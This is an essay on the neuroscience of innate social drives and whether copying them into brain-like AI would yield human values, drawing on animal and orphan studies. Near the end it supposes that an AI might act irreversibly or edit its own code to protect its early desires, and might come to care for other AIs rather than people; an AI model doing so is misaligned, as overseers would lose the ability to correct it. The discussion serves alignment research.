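The circuit seems to detect company mainly by touch. Mice on either side of a perforated wall could hear and smell each other, but after three days they wanted contact about as much as mice kept entirely alone. Isolated mice also took longer to satisfy their need for contact when a drug dulled their sense of touch. Liu and colleagues reduced this need by letting isolated mice run 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, while an unlined tunnel had no effect. The cloth inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons they recorded and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons.

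Evolution could therefore make mice seek company by rewarding soft touch, without giving them a concept of company, because the soft things that touch a mouse are usually other mice. An AI with an exact copy of this reward might be satisfied by a piece of cloth. The circuit also makes a mouse want a companion, which is different from wanting the companion to be well.

The drive for social contact is probably at least partly innate. The isolation and reunion neurons belong to genetically distinct types, and some inbred strains sought much more contact after isolation than others did. But all the mice had lived with other mice before the experiment, so experience may also have shaped the drive. Mice bred without certain touch neurons sought less contact after isolation, which could mean that the drive needs touch to develop, or just that these mice noticed their isolation less.

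Other social drives have their own circuits. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk cites work from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech on a different set of hypothalamic neurons, which combine the animal's current drive with social contact to control mating.

### Where the brain has the most cell types

Two atlases of the mouse brain suggest that the hypothalamus and brainstem have enough cell types for many such circuits. Each recorded which genes were active in about four million cells or cell nuclei, and grouped similar ones into clusters that serve as provisional cell types. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) found 4,998 clusters, with the greatest variety in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus, pons and medulla. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023)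 found 5,322 clusters, with the most in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The cortex and closely related structures take up 4 to 15 times as much space as the other major regions but had only an intermediate number of clusters.

The atlases used different methods but largely agree about which regions are diverse. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* reports a correlation of 0.91 between the atlases' cluster counts across regions.

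Marblestone thinks evolution needed this variety of cell types to wire up innate circuits, and sees it as support for Byrnes's division of the brain. Yao and colleagues similarly suggest that the lower part of the brain has many dedicated cell types because it handles survival functions such as feeding and reproduction.

However, the cell types in the atlas are more alike in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain than in the cortex, so the comparison depends partly on how finely one divides the cells. The pattern also doesn't quite match Byrnes's boundary. He assigns the amygdala to the learning subsystem, but in the atlas the extended amygdala has many small, closely related clusters, like the hypothalamus.

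### The symbol grounding problem

No sense organ detects a colleague's respect the way a mouse's skin detects soft touch. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed, presumably because some innate circuit produces a negative reward. But he had to learn what a scientist is, and his genome could not have specified which of his neurons would come to represent one. His example illustrates the symbol grounding problem, cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the difficulty of connecting symbols to the things they stand for.

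In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of his introduction to brain-like AI, Byrnes argues that genes can't simply wire the right neurons to the shame circuit, because those neurons acquire their meaning through experience. He adds that saying the brain learns the connection isn't enough, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when the connection is right.

Byrnes's own answer relies on his two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with largely random connections and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed. He thinks they work together as follows:

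1. The steering subsystem has its own simple senses. For example, a midbrain area called the superior colliculus can detect faces and sudden movements without help from the cortex.
2. These detectors trigger innate responses. If something small and dark scuttles towards a child, she flinches.
3. A thought assessor, a learned circuit probably in the striatum or amygdala, receives activity from the cortex and tries to predict the flinch just before it happens.
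4. The steering subsystem's actual response corrects the prediction. Connections from neurons that helped to predict the flinch get stronger, and unhelpful ones get weaker.
5. Eventually the idea of a spider is enough to activate the assessor, and the steering subsystem reacts to the assessor's output much as it would to a real spider.

The genome only has to specify the detector, the response and where the assessor sends its output. It doesn't have to identify the neurons that represent spiders, because training finds them. Byrnes suspects that the brain has hundreds or thousands of these assessors, each for a different signal.

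### Learning to laugh

Many biologists think laughter evolved to show that a fight is only play. Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as when a father tickles his baby.

Suppose the baby's laughter assessor receives input from two groups of neurons in her cortex, one that responds to her father's wiggling fingers and one that responds to the living room. The assessor's prediction is the sum of the strengths of its active connections, and after each event every active connection changes by half the error. Her father alternates between tickling her in the living room and sitting there quietly with her.

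| Event | Predicted laughter | Actual laughter | Strength of "fingers" afterwards | Strength of "living room" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickling | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sitting quietly | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Tickling | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Sitting quietly | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

If they continue, "fingers" approaches 1 and "living room" approaches 0. The baby will then start laughing when her father wiggles his fingers from across the room. As she grows up, jokes may come to make her laugh because the assessor can draw on more abstract concepts, such as a moment of confusion or social awkwardness that turns out to be harmless.

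But nobody tickles an adult who has just heard a joke, so the assessor should eventually stop predicting laughter. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem sometimes adopts the assessor's prediction as its own output. The woman then laughs because the assessor predicted laughter, and her laugh confirms the prediction.

He uses the same idea to explain why people don't feel safe from a spider once they close their eyes. If only the sight of a spider produced a negative reward, people would learn to close their eyes. Because the thought of a nearby spider also produces a negative reward, they learn to get away from it.

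The brain also needs a way to stop false predictions from confirming themselves forever. In Byrnes's example, a child is frightened of a visitor. After a while, other circuits calm her down because nothing bad has happened, and her assessors then learn to predict calm.

There is some evidence for parts of this account. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that experiments on tickled rats have found laughter circuits, although the experiments can't show how a joke comes to activate them. He also describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which crude innate detectors taught more sophisticated concepts. The model started with a simple detector for one object making another move, and labelled whatever caused the movement as a hand. Once a face detector was added, the model could learn where people were looking by assuming that eyes tend to look towards hands.

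In imprinting, for example, a gosling learns the appearance of a prominent nearby object, usually its mother, between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests a simple visual detector trains a "mother" assessor during those hours, after which the assessor's learning rate drops to zero. Goslings sometimes imprint on boots or boxes, as we would expect if the detector is crude. Marblestone thinks songbirds may build something like a thought assessor to judge their own songs.

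### From another person's feelings to a reward

Compassion poses a harder problem, because it responds to what someone else feels. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a paper based on an essay he first posted in 2024. Suppose Maya sees her friend Tom looking miserable. On Byrnes's account, the following happens within a fraction of a second:

1. Innate detectors for things like faces, voices and gait turn on a signal in Maya's steering subsystem that indicates another person. A thought assessor has learned to predict this signal, so just thinking about Tom can also turn it on.
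2. Maya's attention moves involuntarily to Tom and away from the state of her own body.
3. Her cortex usually represents her own feelings, but now it represents whatever feeling fits her thoughts about Tom. Her concept of misery becomes active.
4. An assessor that has learned to predict Maya's own misery responds to this concept. Because the other-person signal is on, her steering subsystem treats the misery as Tom's.

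The assessor must also stop learning when Maya isn't paying attention to her own body. Otherwise, it would learn that Tom's misery doesn't predict hers and stop responding to his.

Byrnes thinks attention and learning rates matter for simpler fears too. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, an assessor could learn to associate the singer with fear. An involuntary shift of attention prevents this by replacing the daydream with thoughts of the spider, so the assessor learns to associate spiders with fear instead.

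He calls the brief activation of another person's apparent feeling a "transient empathetic simulation." It is faster than ordinary empathy and doesn't have to lead to kindness, since people need to detect someone's misery to enjoy it as well as to relieve it. What happens next depends on whether Maya's steering subsystem currently treats Tom as a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels. Byrnes presents this as a circuit diagram, but roughly it amounts to

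R = c × f × a × p

Here R is Maya's reward, and c is 1 if the other-person signal is on and 0 if it is off. The friend–enemy setting f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, a is how important the encounter feels, and p is how good or bad Tom seems to feel. Suppose the signal is on (c = 1), Tom is a friend (f = 1), the encounter feels very important to her (a = 2), and he seems miserable (p = −3). Her reward is then −6. If she cheers him up until p = 1, her reward rises to 2. If he were an enemy (f = −1), the same misery would give her a reward of 6.

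Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want to be liked. Eye contact strongly activates the other-person signal, and someone who makes eye contact with Maya is usually thinking about her. She is therefore especially sensitive to Tom's feelings when they are about her, and learns to want him to think well of her. In *Social drives 1*, he divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | Tom is thinking about something else | Tom is thinking about Maya |
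|---|---|---|
| Tom is a friend | Sympathy reward: Maya wants him to be happy | Approval reward: Maya wants him to like her |
| Tom is an enemy | Schadenfreude reward: Maya wants him to suffer | Provocation reward: Maya wants to pick a fight with him |

### How sympathy switches off or reverses

Sympathy can fail through any term in the formula. If Maya doesn't think about Tom, or thinks of him as less than a person, c is 0 and she feels nothing. If she comes to see him as an enemy, f becomes negative and his suffering pleases her. If he seems unimportant to her, a is small and so is her sympathy. Because p depends on how Tom seems to her, she may feel fine about his situation if she wrongly believes he is happy.

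Sympathy reward can encourage these failures. When Tom's misery gives Maya a reward of −6, she can raise it to 0 by looking away, which may be easier than helping him. She might also persuade herself that he deserves to suffer. Byrnes thinks the harder question is why people don't always do this. He suggests that they enjoy being seen as compassionate (an approval reward), that anxiety keeps drawing their attention back to the problem, and that other drives such as love contribute.

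Sympathy can also go wrong when it works as designed, because it responds to how people seem to feel, not to what they want. By itself, it would favour secretly putting an antidepressant in an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually stops people from doing such things.

### What experiments have tested

Byrnes is very confident about innate detectors and thought assessors, and fairly confident about his account of attention and empathetic simulation. He describes his account of the specific social instincts as "much more new and speculative." He draws on research about the superior colliculus, learning in the amygdala, and the brainstem's influence on attention, but nobody has shown that these mechanisms combine to produce compassion.

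Nobody has found the other-person signal either. Byrnes guesses that it comes from one of the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, where Liu and colleagues found their isolation and reunion neurons. But he attributes loneliness to a separate circuit. The other-person signal should also respond when an animal only thinks about an absent companion, and Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

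Animal behaviour provides only weak support for the kind of circuit Byrnes proposes. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites an experiment in which rats released trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly towards. Such a circuit could be involved, but Byrnes admits that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

Several of his claims could turn out to be wrong:

- Researchers who trace the outputs of an innate face detector should find a group of cells that also responds to other signs of an animal's own species.
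- The brain should have at least two predictors of bodily arousal. One, probably in the amygdala, should respond when a situation is stressful for oneself. The other, probably in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, should also respond when someone else seems stressed.
- The friend–enemy setting should depend on two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, probably in the medial hypothalamus. If so, experimenters who switched from one group to the other should be able to reverse an animal's reaction to a companion's distress.
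- Social instincts should respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think.
- People who are less easily aroused should tend to care more about status relative to compassion. Byrnes hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

The reversal experiment would be the most informative, because a theory based on simple rewards for happy sounds wouldn't predict its result. But Byrnes is unsure where most of these cells are, so failing to find them in one place wouldn't refute his theory. Marblestone told Patel that the theory is very speculative and that it's hard to say exactly what the next experiment should be.

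### Turner's argument about the genome

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, starts from the same puzzle but expects the genome to specify much less. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, he argues that genes can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, family or cheating on a partner. Similarly, before training a neural network, AI developers can't write a program that will reliably find its concept of a tree. But genes can connect a simple detector for cute faces to the eyes, because the eyes' nerve cells are in a predictable place.

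Caring about others does not seem to depend on a circuit that checks a particular place in the brain for the concept of a person. The concept might have a usual location, as edge detectors do in V1. But people who are blind from birth develop a very different arrangement of brain areas, which should make such a circuit fail, and they still care about others. Turner eventually estimated a chance of about 3% that the genome can access several interesting kinds of thought.

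This is a strong argument that a reward can't be wired directly to a learned concept, and Byrnes agrees that it can't. The argument is much weaker against thought assessors, which can learn to detect a concept wherever it develops. One commenter on Turner's essay argued that a simple innate detector can train a more accurate learned one, as in imprinting. Another pointed out that circuits for regulating the body evolved long before the cortex. If the cortex learns to predict what those circuits will do, the idea of an armed attacker becomes linked to fear without the genome having to specify where that idea is stored.

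Turner replied that imprinting depends on things an animal can see, so it doesn't show that the genome can access abstract concepts. For example, he couldn't think of any crude signal that would reliably indicate being cheated. Byrnes has proposed a signal for other people's feelings, but it isn't obvious how the same circuit would detect cheating.

### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, an account of values that needs only simple innate rewards. CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, summarises it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) with the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke or spend time with the friend. Similar situations later reactivate these thoughts. Pope and Turner call such a learned influence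 on decisions a shard, and they think human values consist of many shards.

Shard theory and Byrnes's account both combine innate rewards with learned concepts. They differ mainly in how much they require of the innate rewards. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that a desire lasts only if it continues to predict reward. If smiles were the only reward, he would expect a person's affection for a friend to fade after an illness paralysed the friend's face. He therefore thinks the brain must also reward the belief that the friend is happy, which requires something like his compassion circuit.

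Defenders of shard theory can reply that people protect the values they already have. Someone who cares about a friend will avoid choices that would make them stop caring. People remain attached to friends who can't smile, but both theories can explain this. To decide between them, researchers would need to find out whether thinking about the friend's happiness still produces an innate reward signal. If it does, anyone trying to reconstruct human rewards has to find the circuit that produces it. If shard theory is right, a few simple rewards might be enough, provided the learner also has suitable experiences.

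Some critics think both theories give genes too small a role. *The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise shard theory, and objects that the theory implies genes shape the brain mostly before birth. Byrnes replied that innate rewards can change as the brain matures, as when sex drive increases at puberty. One defender of shard theory guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in people's values. Heritability is compatible with either theory, because someone born with a stronger reward for other people's smiles might learn to value friendship more.

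### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

The symbol grounding problem would be easier to solve if the cortex had some innate concepts. Byrnes acknowledges that rejecting learning from scratch is one possible solution, but he doesn't think it's the right one.

Learning from scratch, as Byrnes uses the term, allows for some innate structure. He would still say that an artificial vision network learns from scratch if its designers chose its layers and which units can connect, but its connection strengths began random. Similarly, genes might ensure that one part of the cortex receives sounds and another receives images. But that wouldn't be enough to attach social rewards to the right ideas, because hearing that one acquaintance finds you attractive may feel very different from hearing the same about another, although both thoughts involve the same areas of the cortex.

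Experience seems to affect even basic perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A commenter on Turner's essay cites a 1960s study in which American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while the illusion didn't affect San foragers in the Kalahari. This suggests that people learn some of what seems built into their vision, but it doesn't show that the cortex starts without any concepts. If it starts with some, evolution could have wired rewards to them directly, and researchers would have to look for innate social rewards in the cortex as well as in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

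## Would human innate rewards give an AI human values if it were brought up differently?

A person's adult values depend on her innate rewards, how her brain learns, and her life experience. Developers who copied the steering subsystem perfectly would reproduce only the innate rewards. In *Two paths forward*, a chapter of his introduction to brain-like AI, Byrnes describes a plan to combine suitable social instincts with suitable life experience to produce an AI with prosocial values. He admits that this is somewhat oversimplified, and nobody knows how much life experience contributes.

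A toy example shows how much it could matter. Suppose developers give two identical AIs a single social reward:

reward = familiarity × relief − effort

Relief is how much the AI reduces someone's distress. Familiarity is 1 if the AI grew up with that kind of individual and 0 otherwise. One AI grows up in a human family and the other in a data centre among other AIs. Later, each has the chance to free a person from a stuck lift and to save another AI from deletion. Either act relieves 5 units of distress and takes 1 unit of effort.

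| | Reward for freeing the person | Reward for saving the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grew up among people | 1 × 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 × 5 − 1 = −1 |
| Grew up among AIs | 0 × 5 − 1 = −1 | 1 × 5 − 1 = 4 |

The two AIs have identical reward functions, but the first helps only the person and the second helps only the AI. Developers could delete the familiarity term so that everyone's distress counts, but each AI would still have to learn from whoever was around what distress looks like and who can feel it.

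### Rats that grew up with another strain

Rats seem to follow something like the toy rule. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) put a free rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a small container with a door that opened only from the outside. They repeated this for an hour a day over 12 days and counted how many free rats learned to open the door. The free rats were all white Sprague-Dawley males. Some of the trapped rats were of the same strain, and others were black-and-white Long-Evans rats.

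| The free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Had lived only with its own strain | Cagemate of its own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Had lived only with its own strain | Stranger of its own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Had lived only with its own strain | Stranger of the other strain | 4 of 16 |
| Had lived with a rat of the other strain | That same rat | 5 of 7 |
| Had lived with a rat of the other strain | Stranger of the other strain | 8 of 12 |
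| Grew up with the other strain from birth | Stranger of the other strain | 5 of 8 |
| Grew up with the other strain from birth | Stranger of its own strain | 1 of 8 |

The fostered rats in the last two rows favored the strain that raised them over their own. Only one freed a stranger of its own strain, and it was also the only one that had been with pups of that strain after its eyes opened, although one animal is weak evidence.

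Rats that opened the door for a trapped rat of a familiar strain usually did so again the next day, which suggests they found it rewarding. The trapped rats gave about as many alarm calls whether or not their strain was familiar, so differences in distress probably don't explain the results.

The fostered rats were more anxious than the other rats, and those that opened the door started opening it on about day 8, compared with day 4 or 5 for the other rats. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had no group of rats fostered by mothers of their own strain, so they can't tell whether the anxiety came from the fostering or from the unfamiliar strain. Anxiety alone can't explain why the fostered rats helped one strain and not the other, but the groups were small.

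Later evidence is mixed. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, found that four of seven studies reported differences between strains or levels of familiarity. In one experiment it covers, adult rats favoured their own group but adolescents treated their own group and outsiders alike, so age may change how the same drive works.

Two weeks with one rat of another strain was enough to make most rats help strangers that resembled it. This is encouraging, because an AI might similarly come to care about people in general after living with a few. It is also worrying, because an AI that spent its formative period with copies of itself might come to care about other AIs but not people.

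### A human upbringing without human drives

The opposite approach is to give an AI a loving family and not worry about its innate rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, argued against this approach in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a science fiction story in which a captain finds a lever that makes an alien ship pass through asteroids. He pries it off and installs it on his own ship, where it still works. In reality, a lever does nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks a kind upbringing is like the lever, and that the machinery it depends on is in the child's genes.

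Yudkowsky's argument relies on a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it also has to detect cold and grow fur in response. Someone who sees only the cold and the fur might think the cold alone causes the fur. Similarly, children respond to kindness with kindness because evolution gave them complicated machinery for responding to how others treat them. Yudkowsky adds that children don't simply copy what they hear or see. Those who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages turn it into a new language with a full grammar, and Soviet indoctrination failed to produce selfless workers.

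He concludes that a paperclip maximiser with loving parents would still grow up to be a paperclip maximiser. This seems right, and it is a good objection to relying on upbringing alone. It doesn't count against Byrnes, who quotes the essay with approval and wants to install the innate reward machinery first.

Yudkowsky also claims that programming an AI to be nice unconditionally would be easier than programming it to become nice if its parents are kind. This claim is less convincing for an AI that learns its concepts from scratch. Its programmers can't tell it to be nice to people until it has learned what people are, so even unconditional niceness would depend partly on its experience.

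Several families have raised chimpanzees like children, which is the closest anyone has come to testing a human upbringing without human drives. One of them, Viki, learned to say only four words despite speech therapy. Her vocal anatomy was part of the problem, and others later learned many signs. *The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees* (Freeman and Ross, 2014) explains that many pet chimpanzees wear clothes and eat at the table until they become too large and dangerous to keep at home.

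Freeman and Ross watched 60 chimpanzees in zoos and sanctuaries, 36 of them former pets or performers, for a total of 1,385 hours. Chimpanzees that had lived mainly with other chimpanzees for their first four years spent 8.6% of their time grooming others, compared with 3.2% for those that had mixed company and 2.4% for those that had lived mainly with humans. Those that had grown up with other chimpanzees were also more likely to eat faeces, which chimpanzees may learn from each other. The groups didn't differ significantly in play or aggression.

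Growing up in a human home therefore seems to change chimpanzees without making them behave like humans. *Assessing the sociability of former pet and entertainment chimpanzees* likewise found that friendly behaviour was most common between chimpanzees that had both spent their infancy mostly with other chimpanzees. But only six of Freeman and Ross's chimpanzees had lived mainly with humans, and breeders typically take pet chimpanzees from their mothers soon after birth, which could cause lasting harm by itself. Chimpanzees also differ from children in their bodies and in how they learn, so different innate rewards may not be the only reason they don't grow up to be like us.

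### Human drives without the usual care

Children in Romania's institutions had human innate rewards but were severely deprived of ordinary care. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care for such children. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children* describes how the researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions at an average age of 22 months. They drew names from a hat to decide who would move to trained foster families and who would stay. They also recruited 72 children of the same age who lived with their biological families.

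When the children were 12, Humphreys and colleagues asked their carers about callous and unemotional traits, such as indifference to other people's feelings. According to *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, the average scores of the two groups didn't differ significantly. But the children assigned to stay in institutions were 7.2 times more likely to score above the cut-off for high levels of these traits. Foster care may mainly have prevented extreme cases, or the result may depend on where the cut-off was set.

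The effect was stronger in boys. Their benefit from foster care was linked to how well carers had responded to their distress at age three and a half, not to how warm the carers were. If this holds up, having carers respond well to distress matters more than affection in general.

The trial may underestimate the effect of deprivation because the researchers didn't stop anyone from moving the remaining children into families, and many of those children left the institutions in the following years.

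Another study followed 165 children whom English families had adopted from Romania in the early 1990s, along with 52 adoptees born in the UK. Most of the Romanian children had entered an institution in the first weeks of life. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood* argues that they were therefore unlikely to have been placed there because of obvious disabilities. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that 26 of the 101 children who spent more than six months in institutions developed quasi-autism, a pattern of autism-like features. Children who left before six months had about the same low risk of lasting difficulties as the UK adoptees.

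Years in an ordinary family did not always undo the effects of early deprivation. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* lists autism symptoms in adulthood and a lack of normal reserve with strangers among the specific consequences of that deprivation.

These studies show that innate rewards don't guarantee normal social development. But that development can be robust, since about three quarters of the children who spent more than six months in institutions did not develop quasi-autism. The institutions deprived children of many things at once, so developers can't tell from these studies which experiences an AI would need.

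Upbringing may also change how a child learns. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning*, based on the Bucharest trial, links early deprivation to poorer learning of associations, and through this to depression and social problems. If upbringing does change learning, the effects of innate rewards, learning algorithm and experience aren't independent. Developers who copied a healthy adult's learning algorithm would be copying something that a normal childhood had helped to produce.

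### What twin studies can show

Twin studies seem to suggest that upbringing hardly matters. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes accepts that genes predict much of an adult's personality and that parenting, apart from abuse and neglect, has little lasting effect.

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose researchers measure callousness and find a correlation of 0.6 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins. A simple estimate of heritability doubles the difference, giving 0.5, which would mean that genetic differences account for half of the variation in callousness among these people. The same method could estimate the heritability of generosity or any other prosocial trait.

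Byrnes thinks that learning from innate rewards would produce this pattern. People differ genetically in what they find rewarding, and they keep learning throughout their lives. A child adapts to her parents while she lives with them. After she leaves home, she tries other jobs, friends and cities, and eventually settles into whatever suits her own rewards. Exceptions such as childhood phobias and regional accents can last for life.

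He also thinks parents have surprisingly little control over what their children find rewarding. A defiant child might enjoy a defiant thought 3,000 times a day, while her parents might praise her only a few times. They can't see her thoughts, so they sometimes praise the wrong thing, and she may not enjoy the praise.

This is a plausible account of why children of the same parents turn out so differently. But heritability doesn't measure how much of a trait is innate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* warns against confusing the two. If everyone had the same innate sympathy reward, twin studies would not detect it, because it would explain none of the differences between people, even though it could be the reason anyone is kind at all.

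Heritability also depends on how much people's environments differ. An essay on Econlib, drawing on the geneticist Kevin Mitchell, points out that upbringing may seem unimportant within the American middle class but more important across a wider range of environments. Suppose that in a middle-class sample, genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance in callousness and differences in upbringing contribute another 4, so heritability is 4/8, or 50%. If a broader sample also included children from deprived institutions, and the variance due to upbringing rose to 12, heritability would fall to 4/16, or 25%, even though the effects of the genes hadn't changed. An AI's upbringing would probably differ more from a middle-class American one than any child's in either sample.

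Genes can also affect values without affecting rewards. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that someone whose genes make him small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and so may learn to be anxious. This anxiety would appear heritable in twin studies, but an AI with the same innate rewards and no body to protect would have no reason to learn it.

### Culture and norms

Children with similar innate rewards learn different norms in different places. According to Cecilia Heyes's review *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024), most societies forbid killing and encourage sharing, but they vary widely in how much harm they tolerate, particularly towards women and outsiders, and in how much help they expect people to give. An earlier cross-cultural study found that children's norms of fairness already differ between societies by the age of nine.

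Other findings look more universal. Adults in experimental games often give money to strangers they will never meet again, even when everyone is anonymous. Many will also pay to punish someone who fails to contribute to a common fund. Six-year-olds give something up to punish an unfair division between two other people, and three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something the wrong way.

Many researchers infer that people inherit psychological mechanisms specifically for norms. On this view, one mechanism lets people work out the rules of their local culture, and another makes them want to follow those rules and punish those who don't.

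Heyes thinks culture also supplies some of the psychological mechanisms. She argues that people genetically inherit only general-purpose processes, which other animals share. Children then build on their understanding of other minds to develop the ability to reason explicitly about norms, through conversation and other interactions with the people around them. She calls such a culturally inherited ability a "cognitive gadget."

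Heyes doesn't claim to have proved this, and the early appearance of norms doesn't settle the question, because by the age of three children have already spent thousands of hours with people who tell them what to do. But if she is right, an AI with copied innate rewards would need the kind of childhood in which people learn to understand rules and care about them, not just a list of human rules.

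Byrnes also thinks that people learn norms mostly with general-purpose machinery, but the approval reward he describes could make an AI want to follow whatever norms the people around it enforce. The AI's behavior would still depend heavily on who those people were, since the same reward could motivate a child to share her food in one society and to shun outsiders in another.

### How an AI's life would differ

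Byrnes distinguishes two ways to argue that an AI with human social instincts would be safe. The first is to look at how humans behave, which would work if the AI resembled humans in every respect. Since it won't, researchers would need the second, which is to understand how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and then work out what they would produce in an AI. He says nobody has written the textbook on this yet.

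The copied instincts would probably also be incomplete. Byrnes thinks researchers can realistically hope to understand perhaps 20% of the circuitry, which might account for 80% of human social intuitions and behaviour.

Some of the differences in experience would plausibly disturb particular drives:

| Difference | Drives most at risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No body | Need for company | Soft touch satisfies this need in mice. Without touch, an AI might never be satisfied, or might be satisfied by whatever replaced touch in its code. |
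| No helpless childhood | Attachment and sympathy | The AI would never depend on a carer who relieved its distress. |
| Many copies | Loyalty to familiar individuals | Its most familiar companions might be other AIs. |
| Much greater speed | Desire for approval | People would react too slowly and too rarely to teach it much. |
| No equals | Fairness and returning favours | It might never need anyone's cooperation or fear anyone's anger. |

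These are guesses, because nobody has built such an AI. The effects could also interact. For example, an AI that thinks much faster than people would have more reason to spend its time with copies of itself.

An AI's lack of a body may be the easiest problem to solve. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says that programmers could give an AI a virtual body and even virtual hormones. He cites the Irish writer Christopher Nolan, who was quadriplegic all his life and still became an acclaimed author and poet. But Byrnes is defending the claim that intelligence doesn't require a fully working body, and Nolan still grew up among people who looked after him. To supply the right bodily signals, developers would first have to know which ones human values depend on.

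An AI's speed and its ability to be copied are harder to change, because they are part of what would make it useful. If an AI thought 1,000 times faster than a person, a one-minute conversation would last nearly 17 hours from its point of view. Developers could slow it down whenever it talked to people, but most of its experience would then come from the time between conversations.

An AI could also be much more intelligent than any human, and Byrnes doesn't know whether that would systematically change its motives. He sees no obvious relationship between intelligence and kindness in people, and even if there were one, he would hesitate to extrapolate it far beyond the human range.

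### Could developers give an AI a childhood?

One response to these differences is to make the AI's early life more human. *Anthropomorphic Reasoning about Neuromorphic AGI Safety*, a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues, proposes installing human social instincts in an AI and then raising it in a loving human family, which avoids the detached lever fallacy. Byrnes guesses that this upbringing would probably work as a form of life experience, but doubts that it is necessary or practical.

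His practical worry is that live conversation with people would slow an AI's upbringing, so companies that skipped it would finish first. Computer chips switch about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers could run the brain's algorithms in parallel only one ten-thousandth as well as the brain does, an AI could think 1,000 times faster than a person and get 20 years of experience in about a week. If its upbringing also required 3,000 hours of live conversation, that alone would take 125 days. Several copies could shorten the delay by talking to different people at once and combining what they learned, though each copy might learn slightly less.

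Byrnes therefore wonders whether an AI could learn mostly by watching people, since developers can speed up videos. He thinks that people tend to imitate those they admire, and that Western cultures exaggerate the importance of direct teaching. Developers could have more control over whom an AI admires than parents have with their teenagers, because they could label the people in the videos whom it should admire.

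But watching people may be a poor substitute for interacting with them. The people in a video aren't thinking about the viewer, so an AI couldn't learn from them what it is like to gain or lose someone's approval. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues' rat experiments also suggest that contact has to be fairly close. Most rats didn't help rats of an unfamiliar strain after spending an hour a day with them for 12 days, but did after living with one for two weeks. Byrnes doesn't want to eliminate interaction, but he may be underestimating how much an AI would need.

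Even a perfect upbringing might not have a lasting effect on a brain-like AI, because the AI would keep learning after its release. As a starting point, Byrnes suggests that its long-term behaviour would depend on its innate rewards and the real world, and hardly at all on how it was brought up. But he adds that people from very different cultures do end up with different moral ideas, and that an AI might do something irreversible, or edit its own code to protect its childhood desires, before the real world had time to change them. Developers therefore need rewards that keep working in the real world in case the effects of its upbringing fade, and they need to get the upbringing right the first time in case those effects become permanent.

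### Growing up in a simulation

Jacob Cannell puts much more weight on the environment. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he argues that powerful AIs will have similar architectures and basic objectives in any case, so developers can influence them mainly through what they experience. He proposes raising AIs in simulated worlds, which he calls simboxes, where they would grow up together, cooperate and compete. These would usually be fantasy worlds with magic in place of modern technology. Without the concept of a computer, the AIs would be unlikely to suspect that their world was simulated.

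Each AI would start out selfish, learning by seeking "empowerment", roughly the ability to influence what happens to it. This would give it a reason to explore before it understood anything. As it learned to predict other individuals, it would form a model of what they want. Developers would then connect this model to the AI's objective, so that the AI gradually came to pursue other individuals' goals.

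The connection raises the symbol grounding problem again. In Cannell's solution, which resembles Byrnes's thought assessors, a crude innate circuit helps the brain find the learned circuit whose activity matches its own. Cannell thinks this has to happen during a critical period and can fail if early experience is too unusual, as when a gosling imprints on a boot. Developers could make the crude circuit more accurate by finding the right part of one trained AI and building it into the next.

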